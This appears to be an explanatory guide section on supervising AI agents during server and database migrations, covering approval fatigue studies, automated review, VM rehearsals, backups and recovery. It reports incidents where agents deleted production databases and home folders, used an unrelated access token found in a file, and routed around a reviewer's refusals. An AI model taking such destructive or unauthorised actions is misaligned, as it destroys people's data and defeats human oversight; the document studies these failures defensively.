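A dangerous action can get through if the program runs it without asking or if a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold for asking makes the first less likely and the second more likely, so the safest setting lies somewhere in between. Turan ran the model on 125 labelled actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying to a test site.

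| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the best settings let a lot through, because the program scored these difficult actions poorly. Sending everything was still worse at each capacity.

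Turan modelled reviewers but did not test any. The main result follows from the assumption that people tire, as Turan acknowledges, and the rate at which they tire is also assumed. A team therefore can't use the model to work out whether its engineers can handle 10 requests or 500. The model also overestimates how accurate reviewers are at the start, since it assumes a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

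Deciding which actions count as risky is also difficult. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real colleagues may disagree less, but before the migration starts, a team should probably agree on which steps need approval.

### The theatre's migration under three approval rules

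Suppose the theatre's migration takes 150 commands, five of which can't be undone, and the 140th deletes the wrong server. The plan might contain the wrong identifier, or the agent might introduce the error when it writes the command. The table uses Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, but halves the reliability so that the results for a fresh reviewer are closer to those in the experiments. All the figures are invented for illustration.

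| What the harness asks the person to approve | Requests | Chance of stopping the deletion if the plan was wrong | Chance if the agent made the mistake later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, once | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Every command | 150 | 10% | 10% |
| The five irreversible steps | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| The plan and the five steps | 6 | Up to 75% | 50% |

A reviewer who approves only the launch is fresh but can't catch a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. Requiring approval for every command covers the later mistake, but by the 140th request the reviewer is hardly reading. The 75% figure assumes that the two reviews are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, because someone who has accepted an identifier once is likely to accept it again.

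Fewer requests also give the reviewer more time for each. At half a minute per request, 150 requests take 75 minutes. In the same time, a reviewer with five requests could spend 15 minutes on each, enough to look up the server in the AWS console and see whether customers are using it.

This comparison depends on how many requests the reviewer can read carefully. If the theatre's engineer could read 150 requests without tiring, approving every command would work as well as approving the five steps, and would also catch some reversible mistakes.

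It depends even more on the harness recognising the five irreversible commands, which is hard from the text alone, as with the `make migrate` command that dropped three tables. *Shall We Approve?* tested commands that ran tools with hidden harmful steps. CAPER's sandbox check let harm through in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems.

### How people answer permission requests

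Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these rates don't prove that people are careless.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

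The 17% is more worrying than the decline, because those testers had seen few prompts and still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often would help, but probably not enough if the requests stay the same. The result may be too pessimistic for a real migration, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the study in support of auto mode, the automated reviewer it was using to replace most prompts.

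The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people engage with a plan in a way they rarely do with a single command. It doesn't show that they find the plan's errors, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

Zhong and colleagues found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved a prompt that didn't give enough information to judge, and some involved both. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed several commands chained together and offered to stop asking about one of them in future.

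According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, the mode Grigorev was using.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate how careful they are, and the result from Anthropic's testers suggests by how much.

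More usefully, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, a request that is clearly about a deletion is more likely to be read properly, provided it isn't lost among routine ones.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its commands as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much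 people used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs (lists of the lines a change adds and removes) were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands or changes to databases and infrastructure. They may just be more careful, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check, which the text of a command often doesn't.

Reviewing habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. People wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved over those months, which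 would justify more approvals. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to review fewer actions in advance and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers research by Anthropic, reports that experienced users approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

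In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its response after roughly 46% of their prompts. Objecting afterwards is a reasonable way to supervise code, which version control can restore. It would also work for a badly configured new server, but it can't bring back a database if the agent has deleted the only copy.

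### Rules written in advance and automated review

A person could avoid many approval requests by writing rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant that took 18 actions over a simulated day. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

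One group approved every action. A second group had a model that let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the person. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
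|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overstepping actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overstepping actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

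The rules mostly failed because participants used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide during the day instead. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for reading private information, though none of the day's tasks required it. It is unclear why participants approved so readily under their own rules.

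The experiment gives no evidence that fewer requests make people more careful. Participants asked to approve every action blocked slightly more than those who received ten requests, although 18 requests in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The experiment does suggest that a rule protects people only if it settles whether an action is allowed. A migration team is better able to write such rules than Yan's participants were, because it knows roughly what the job involves. The theatre can decide beforehand that the agent must never touch the box office's card machine, and enforce this by withholding the password.

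Automated review can handle some of the remaining commands. In the study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of those shown to the testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A launch approval that lists each permitted deletion should make that mistake less likely, though nobody seems to have tested this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

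### Which migration steps need their own approval

Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without review, because version control makes those edits easy to inspect and undo. Zhong and colleagues apply the same principle more widely in YoloFS. It interrupts the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a password, because nobody can undo that. The user reviews everything else once, at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and needed less input from the user.

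A live booking site can't hold back every change until the end, but the theatre can still group the migration steps by what it would take to undo them.

| Step | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List programs, settings and scheduled jobs | Launch approval | The agent only reads. |
| Build the new server and install software | Launch approval | The theatre can delete the server and start again. |
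| Copy the posters and load the database | Launch approval, if the new database is empty | The old server still has everything. |
| Run the reminder job on the new server | Its own, unless test emails go to a dummy address | Nobody can recall an email sent to customers. |
| Cutover | Its own | New bookings soon make it costly to go back. |
| Delete the old server | Its own, a month later | Only the backups remain afterwards. |

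The theatre would therefore ask for one launch approval and at most three others. The launch approval can cover many commands, as long as the agent keeps to the effects listed in the plan, because a mistake in one would waste only time and perhaps some money on server rental.

The theatre shouldn't collect all three approvals in the morning to save time, because the reviewer of the cutover needs the results of the copy, and the reviewer of the deletion needs to know how the new server has performed for a month. Some steps that look like housekeeping, such as "finalising" a cutover in AWS Transform, should also have their own approval request.

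Each of these requests should also contain more than a command. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. For the theatre's last step, the prompt would include the old server's identifier, the date of the latest backup, and how long a restore would take.

The reviewer also needs a clear way to refuse. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. A reviewer who refuses a deletion command should therefore also say whether the agent may try to remove the server by other means.

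In a large migration, such as a bank moving 2,200 servers, a separate approval for each deletion would bring back the problem the rule was meant to solve. The bank could instead approve deletions one wave at a time, with a program comparing every server against the approved list and showing the reviewer only the mismatches. This takes less of the reviewer's attention, but it relies on the list being right, and one careless approval could delete a whole wave. Smaller waves limit the damage but require more approval requests, and no study yet shows what size works best.

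## Testing in a virtual machine before touching the real target

Before a migration runs, a reviewer can only check predictions, whether an agent wrote them or Terraform computed them. A trial in a VM runs the plan on a copy of the target, so the reviewer can see what happened. This also makes the review easier, since anyone can see that a site won't start.

Some faults appear only when the plan runs, such as an outdated machine image, which a Terraform plan probably wouldn't catch. Reviewers also can't tell from the text of a database migration how large the tables are, how busy the database is, or how the program that runs the file will behave, as Yi (2026) points out in *A Fail-Fast PostgreSQL Migration Preflight for CI*.

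A migration command that waits for input can fail in odd ways when nobody is at the keyboard. Payload is a system for managing website content, and its `payload migrate` command applies pending database changes. *Payload Migration Regression Test in CI* (Chaudary, 2026) describes running the command unattended against a throwaway database. After ten minutes it was still waiting for an answer. When Chaudary answered "n", it finished in 9.4 seconds with exit code 0, which indicates success, but it hadn't applied the migration. An agent that checked only the exit code would have reported that the migration had worked.

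### The procedure

A team can copy a server by cloning its disk or by rebuilding it from configuration files. A clone includes things nobody wrote down, which a rebuild would miss. For a full rehearsal, the theatre should clone its old server into one VM and set up a second, empty VM in place of the new server. If the agent's plan omits the reminder job, the job will be on the first VM but not the second, so comparing the two can expose the missing step.

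The team must cut the clone off from live services before it boots. The clone has the same passwords, addresses and scheduled jobs as the real server, and its programs may start using them within seconds. The theatre can block all outgoing connections, then change the live settings one by one, for instance to point to a dummy mail server that stores messages without sending them and to the payment company's test service.

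The agent then runs the plan. If the isolation is sound, it can do this without permission prompts, which saves the reviewer's attention for the launch. But the trial has to use the commands that will run on the real target, and agents often depart from prose plans. For example, if the agent installs a missing library that the plan doesn't mention, the trial can succeed even though the plan as written would fail. The harness should record every command, and the team should add each improvisation to the plan before the next run. By the last run the agent should have nothing left to improvise, and the team can save the commands as a script for a person to approve.

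To judge the result, the team compares it with a baseline recorded from the clone before the run. The live site is no use for this because it is still selling tickets. Olaleke (2026), in *Prove your PostgreSQL restore before a Kubernetes migration*, gives a good example of what to check. Olaleke restored the database of a small order service and counted it as working only if it met four conditions:

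- The application's own account could connect.
- A known order was there, with both of its items.
- The application's account could add a new order with an item.
- The database gave the new order the next number in its series and linked the item to it.

Olaleke did not accept an exit code of 0 or a successful administrator login to the database as proof. An administrator can log in even when the application's account has lost its permissions.

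Counting rows isn't enough either. According to ReviveDB (2026), a backup service, row counts miss a lost constraint. The service compares each restored database with an inventory of the original's tables, rows, constraints, permissions and other parts. At the theatre, one constraint might prevent two bookings for the same seat at the same performance. If the migration lost it, the counts would still match and a test booking would succeed, so the theatre wouldn't discover the fault until two people arrived for the same seat.

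After each run, the team destroys both VMs and starts again from a fresh copy, until a run needs no corrections. Otherwise, a library left over from a failed attempt could make the next attempt succeed. The clone also contains real customers' names and email addresses, so the theatre shouldn't keep it longer than it has to.

Undoing a change can be quicker than making a new copy of the database. retrofit's *Review schema-change branches against a production snapshot without reloading it* (2026) demonstrates this with three proposed changes. One command applies a change to the snapshot and another reverses it, so the next change starts from the same point. The tool also runs the two acceptable changes together, as they will run in production. It refuses the third before anything runs because it would drop a column, which the team's policy forbids. Reversing such a change could recreate the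 column but not its contents, so a team that wants to test deletions needs a fresh copy each time.

A clean trial is stronger evidence for a script than for an agent, because a script will repeat the same commands on the real target while an agent may choose different ones. Even an error-prone agent can pass a few trials by luck.

### Trials in existing tools

The command `nixos-rebuild build-vm` builds a VM from the same text files that describe the real NixOS computer. Garbas, in *Becoming Dangerous*, describes a loop in which Claude Code writes a configuration, builds the VM, reads any errors and tries again. Once the VM starts, the agent can read the logs and check whether each service is running. The user then applies the configuration to the real server.

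Garbas, a long-time contributor to NixOS, argues that whatever works in the VM will also work in production. That is nearly true of the software, because Nix builds the same programs and settings from the same files. But the VM doesn't contain the server's data. For example, an empty copy of Immich, a photo library Garbas recommends, could start perfectly in the VM while the same version failed on the real server because it couldn't convert the existing photo database.

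Test launches in AWS's Application Migration Service include the data. AWS's guide to the service, *Best practices*, recommends testing every server before cutover. The team should log in to each test machine and run acceptance tests, which check that the application does what its users need. One list in the guide recommends testing at least two weeks before the migration, but another recommends one week. The purpose is to leave time for repairs, so two weeks seems better for a complicated system. But a server can change a good deal in two weeks, so a team that tests early should repeat the main checks just before cutover.

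In a code migration, the trial run can produce the finished code. OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* (2026) shows an agent moving two small services to a newer OpenAI API. The harness runs on a trusted computer and keeps the passwords there. For each service, it creates a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment containing only that service's code and the instructions. By default, the example uses Docker, which isolates programs without simulating a whole computer.

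The agent runs the existing tests before it changes anything, so nobody mistakes an old fault for a new one. It then edits the code and reruns the tests. The harness saves the patch, a report and a log, and deletes the sandbox. OpenAI also recommends separate checks that the migration achieved its purpose, which are worth adding because the agent edits the tests as well as the code.

When a coding agent tests a patch, the person who accepts it gets exactly the code that the agent tested. This is rarely true of server migrations, because the team usually throws away the tested copy and repeats the work on the real target.

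Prisma has announced a way to test database migrations on a full copy of production. In July 2026, Madden wrote that customers of Prisma's own hosted database would soon be able to request a "preflight check", which would apply the migration to such a copy and report any failures. The service doesn't appear to have shipped. In September, Madden described it as something Prisma "could" offer (*Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?*, 2026). In October, Datta wrote that Prisma 8 itself was still a release candidate, with general release expected later in the year (*We closed 330 of your most-requested issues with Prisma ORM 8*, 2026).

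A trial on a copy can't prove that a migration is safe to deploy, even if the copy contains every row. The July post overpromised when it said customers would know "with certainty" whether a migration was safe.

### What a trial misses

The theatre's copy could differ from the real system in at least six ways that hide a fault.

| Difference | How it could hide a fault | What would help |
|---|---|---|
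| Data volume | The copy contains only last month's bookings. | Use a full copy for the last trial. |
| Hardware | The VM has more memory than the new server. | Give the VM the same memory and disk space. |
| Credentials | The test account has permissions that the real one lacks. | Compare the two accounts' permissions. |
| Outside services | The payment company's test service accepts connections from any address. | Make one small real payment from the new server before cutover. |
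| Timing | No customers are using the copy. | Simulate bookings during the trial. |
| Later changes | Somebody adds a scheduled job after the theatre makes the copy. | Repeat the inventory just before launch. |

Data volume is a serious problem in larger systems. A step that converts 1,000 rows a second would take less than a minute for the theatre's bookings but nearly 14 hours for a table of 50 million rows. A small sample may also lack a record that causes trouble, such as a customer from 2014 whose name contains a character the new system rejects.

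Timing problems are harder to reproduce because they depend on other people using the database. A database uses locks to make one operation wait while another is using the same table. Yi warns that building an index in the ordinary way can block writes, and that a command to change a table's structure may wait for a lock. On the theatre's idle copy, nothing else holds a lock, so the command finishes at once. On the live database, it might wait ten minutes for a long sales report to finish, with new bookings queuing behind it. The theatre can limit how long the command waits, so that it is cancelled before customers notice.

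A trial also can't test whether the plan names the right target. The old server is `i-0a11`, but its clone has a different identifier, so somebody has to change the identifiers for the trial and change them back for the launch. No trial would catch a wrong identifier in the final version, so a person or a program should check the identifiers again at launch.

A clean trial might even make the reviewer less careful about these gaps. No study seems to have measured this, but the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect. A trial report would be safer to rely on if it listed what the copy lacked alongside the checks that passed.

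### How a trial can damage the real system

If the theatre forgot to isolate its clone, the reminder job would run on both machines that night and customers would get every email twice. Other programs could cause more harm. *Failed Prisma migration locks out machines*, a thread on the hosting company Fly.io's forum, includes a typical start-up script.

The script in that thread runs `prisma migrate deploy`, which applies any pending migrations, every time the web server starts. The database in that case was a local file. If a clone's settings still contained a live database's address, booting the clone would be enough to migrate the live database.

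Older versions of Prisma have a setting that makes a wrong address especially destructive. Migration files record changes to a database but not the resulting structure, so Prisma works out the structure by running the files in order in a temporary "shadow database" and examining the result. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that Prisma normally creates this database and deletes it afterwards. Some cloud hosts don't let programs create databases, so the developer has to create one by hand and give Prisma the address. Prisma then resets whatever database it finds there at the start of a run, and according to Madden it does so without asking.

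*Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, concerns a developer's personal project whose database was hosted on Supabase. On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database's structure and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. The model gave the production database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

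The fullest account is by Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report. The developer had connected Claude directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The episode took about ten minutes. The site lost its users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about tools. Prisma began rebuilding the tables from an outdated folder of migrations that didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared completely. Claude noticed the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

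These accounts appear to rest on the developer's online posts, and Madden seems to describe the same case. Nobody appears to have confirmed the details independently, but the sequence fits Prisma's description of how the shadow database works.

A reviewer could easily have approved the command, because its name suggests a harmless comparison. To see the danger, the reviewer would have had to know that Prisma wipes the shadow database and to recognise the address as the live database's. Prisma warns in its documentation that using one address for both databases "might delete all the data in your database", but someone reading an approval prompt won't see that warning. Prisma 8 has no shadow database, since it compares two versions of the contract without connecting to anything. Projects that stay on Prisma 7 still have one, and in September Madden promised another year of fixes for that version.

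Agents have also deleted real files while trying to work with temporary ones. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports of this with GPT-5.6 in Codex. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally points to the user's home folder, as a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox.

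Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to give each agent its own temporary folder and clean up afterwards. Claude tested the script's safeguards on Guillemot's actual computer and erased 700 GB, including a week's work. A disposable VM would have been a much better place to test a script that deletes files.

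People make similar mistakes without agents. In *Prevent from flyaway clean and migrate based on an env variable*, a post on a software company's support forum, flywaynewbie describes connecting to production from a local machine and accidentally running the project's reset command, which deleted all the production data. The poster asks how to make the command refuse any database that isn't on the local machine. That check would be useful but would also block trials on a copy in the cloud. The command could instead refuse to wipe any database not marked as disposable.

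Withholding the live passwords protects against more mistakes than either check, because a wrong address then causes only a failed login. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, a test environment, but its access token also worked in production, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Anthropic reported in September that models in cybersecurity tests had also reached real systems in 2026, because misconfigurations had connected their supposed simulations to the internet.

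The team should test that the clone is isolated before giving the agent access to it. Somebody can try to connect from inside the clone to the live database, the mail server and the payment company. Every attempt should fail, and if one succeeds, the team needs to close that connection before running the plan.

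## Backups, snapshots and rollback

If the agent damages the real target despite a preview, an approval and a trial, the team needs another copy of the data. How much that copy helps depends on how old it is, where it is stored and who can delete it.

### What each kind of copy survives

A backup is a copy that the team keeps separate from the original and can restore from. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, treats the ability to restore as central. It calls a copy an archive, not a backup, if an application can't load it again.

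A snapshot is quick to make, but it is often stored in the same account as the original, and sometimes on the same disk. A replica is a second live copy that software updates to match the original, usually within seconds. It protects very well against a broken machine but very poorly against a wrong command, because the software copies deletions too. Rolling back requires either one of these copies or an old system that still works.

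The table shows what the theatre could recover in each case, assuming that it still has the old server after cutover.

| Copy | The live disk fails | The agent deletes some bookings | The agent deletes the whole database | Somebody finds damage a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Everything, or nearly | Nothing | Everything, if the replica is a separate resource and the agent left it alone | Nothing |
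| Snapshot in the same account | Data up to the snapshot, if it is on other hardware | Data up to the snapshot | Data up to the snapshot, unless it disappears with the database | Only what an old enough snapshot holds |
| Backup in a separate account | Data up to the backup | Data up to the backup | Data up to the backup | Only what an old enough backup holds |
| Old server | Data up to cutover | Data up to cutover | Data up to cutover | Data up to cutover, if the theatre hasn't deleted the server |

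Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after a faulty program went live. The worst sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion code in a system they didn't know well, and migration agents are often in the same position.

### How much data a restore loses and how long it takes

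Engineers set two targets for recovery. AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* defines the recovery point objective as the maximum acceptable time since the last point from which data can be recovered, and the recovery time objective as the maximum acceptable delay between losing service and restoring it. NIST's *RPO* entry defines the recovery point objective slightly differently, as the point in time to which data must be restored.

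Suppose the theatre runs a 20-minute backup every night at 2:00. It sells about ten bookings an hour between 9:00 and 21:00. One day the agent deletes the database.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The nightly backup starts. |
| 17:00 | The agent deletes the database. |
| 17:30 | A customer phones to say that the site is down. |
| 18:00 | An engineer finds the backup and starts the restore. |
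| 19:30 | The restore finishes. |
| 20:00 | The checks pass and the site reopens. |

The site was down for three hours, and the restore took only half of that. The restored data was 15 hours old, so the 80 bookings made since 9:00 were missing. In the worst case, a deletion just before the next night's backup finishes would lose almost 24 hours and 20 minutes of data. A nightly backup therefore can't meet a recovery point objective of one hour, however reliable it is.

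The 80 customers still have their confirmation emails, but the restored database lists their seats as free. If the theatre reopens at 20:00 without re-entering those bookings, it will start selling the same seats twice. The theatre could find the missing bookings in the payment company's records, but a recovery estimate should include the time this takes.

Unlike an accident, a migration happens at a time the team knows in advance. The theatre can stop taking bookings and make a fresh backup before running the plan. If the migration fails before the site reopens, restoring that backup loses no bookings.

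Backing up and restoring are harder with a large system. In Google's example, copying a transaction to a replica takes seconds, exporting the database takes 40 minutes and a full backup of the underlying files takes hours. Restoring probably takes about as long as backing up. A team with that system might take a quick snapshot before each risky step and keep an older full backup in case the snapshot fails.

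The harm an outage does also depends on its timing. AWS gives the example of a payroll system, which matters most just before payday. For the theatre, a three-hour outage would be a nuisance on a Monday morning but a crisis just before a sold-out performance.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, and the backups seemed to be gone too. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day, before anybody had recovered the data.

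According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk from the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

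Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups were lost with it. PocketOS restored its newest usable copy, which was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway gave its side in the following days. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab confirmed much of the story but described the tokens and backups differently.

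| | Crane, before the recovery | Abdelwahab, after it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | It deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation. | It did. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action, but the programming interface didn't. |
| The token | Every Railway token had full powers, and nothing warned PocketOS of this. | This token had full access to the account. Narrower ones existed, but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. |
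| The backups | Railway deleted them with the volume. | They looked unavailable in the interface. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. |
| The data | Three months of it were missing. | Railway recovered the database. |

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper stepping in. The whole recovery took longer. Crane was still without an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion, and he announced the recovery on Sunday.

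Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treated the missing months of data as a permanent loss, but Tom's Hardware later reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

It isn't clear which kind of backup Railway used, because Cooper mentioned both ordinary and disaster backups. The evidence for the agent's reasons comes mostly from Crane's account and from an explanation the agent wrote when he questioned it, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a language model's later explanation of an action isn't reliable evidence of what caused it.

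PocketOS and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies they couldn't see or restore themselves. A customer in that position doesn't know whether the data can be recovered or how long that will take.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and to the deletion of backups, which would have made this case much less serious. But 48 hours is short for a mistake that nobody notices at once. A volume deleted on Friday evening would be gone for good by Sunday evening. Google says such delays are commonly 15 to 60 days. In a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer reported adding a separate backup to the standard ones after reading Crane's post, which is the safer response.

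### Why the agent must not be able to delete the backups

A backup is useful only if it survives the mistake that destroys the original. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent deletes the live database in one migration in 1,000, and that the backup is missing or broken one time in 1,000 for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing both is then one in a million per migration. If the command that deletes the database can also delete the backup, that chance rises to about one in 1,000, and the backup adds almost no protection.

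No credential that the agent can reach should be able to delete the backups. This applies to every password and token on the machine where the agent runs, including those it was never meant to use, such as the domain token at PocketOS.

Deleting the original must not delete its backups. When the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deleted a database or its volume, the same command also removed the backups from the customer's view. A reviewer who searched those commands only for the word "backup" would have missed the risk.

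Keeping backups in a separate account can meet both conditions. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* recommends copying backups to another account to protect against insiders and stolen credentials, and this also helps protect against honest mistakes. The theatre's agent could have permission to request new backups but not to delete or overwrite old ones, shorten their retention period, or delete the key that decrypts them. An expiry rule in the backup account can remove old copies without involving the agent.

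Grigorev lists several such steps in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so `terraform destroy` no longer deletes them. He also stored copies in S3, Amazon's file storage service, with versioning, which keeps earlier versions of a file when somebody deletes it. He turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. As he acknowledges, somebody can switch that protection off from the command line. It slows down a mistake, but an agent with administrator credentials could turn it off as part of an attempted fix.

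Before launch, the team can test whether the backups are separated from the agent's access by trying to delete a test backup with the agent's credentials. It should also search the agent's machine for forgotten tokens, since an old token in a settings file may be unrestricted even if the agent's main credentials are properly restricted.

### Testing the restore every night

Backups can fail without anybody noticing. The file may be empty, its password may be lost, or the restore may take two days when the business expected two hours. Google argues that only a complete restore proves that recovery works, and that teams should automate this test because people do tedious manual tests badly or rarely.

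Grigorev had assumed before February that his backups would be there, and he hadn't fully tested a restore. He then built a routine that runs every night:

1. At 2:00, AWS makes its usual automatic backup of the database.
2. At about 3:00, a small program creates a new database from that backup. This takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program runs a simple query on the new database, such as counting the rows in one table.
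4. If the query works, the routine stops the new database but keeps it, so that Grigorev pays for storage and not for computing.
5. The routine deletes the copy from the night before.

With this, he knows how long a restore takes and has a recent copy of the database to start if the live one fails. The routine is cheap enough for a small site, and most of its steps would suit the theatre.

The query is the weak point, because a row count would succeed even if last month's records were missing. Checks like Olaleke's would catch more. The theatre could also check that the newest booking in the copy is from the previous evening, which would expose a backup job that had been saving the same old data for weeks.

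The nightly restore test also deletes a database that closely resembles the live one. The program that deletes it should have permission to delete only databases marked as test copies, because it could otherwise delete the live database by mistake.

Practice seems to have helped Google in February 2011, when Gmail lost a significant amount of user data and engineers restored it from tape. They had simulated such a recovery many times, so they could estimate how long it would take, and they recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time. This is Google's own account of a success. PocketOS, by contrast, went 30 hours without being able to give its customers a realistic estimate.

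### YoloFS and changes that wait for a person

Restoring a whole database or disk is a clumsy way to undo one bad command. With YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, undoing a mistake may not require a restore.

YoloFS holds the agent's changes in a separate staging area. When the agent edits an existing file, YoloFS copies the file and applies the edit to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves it on the disk. To the agent, the edits and deletions appear to have happened. At the end, the user sees a list of all the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

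YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned changes stay in the record, so the user can see what went wrong.

A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a data migration script also emptied the data files and removed a folder. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, including the data migration, without being told to look for destructive changes.

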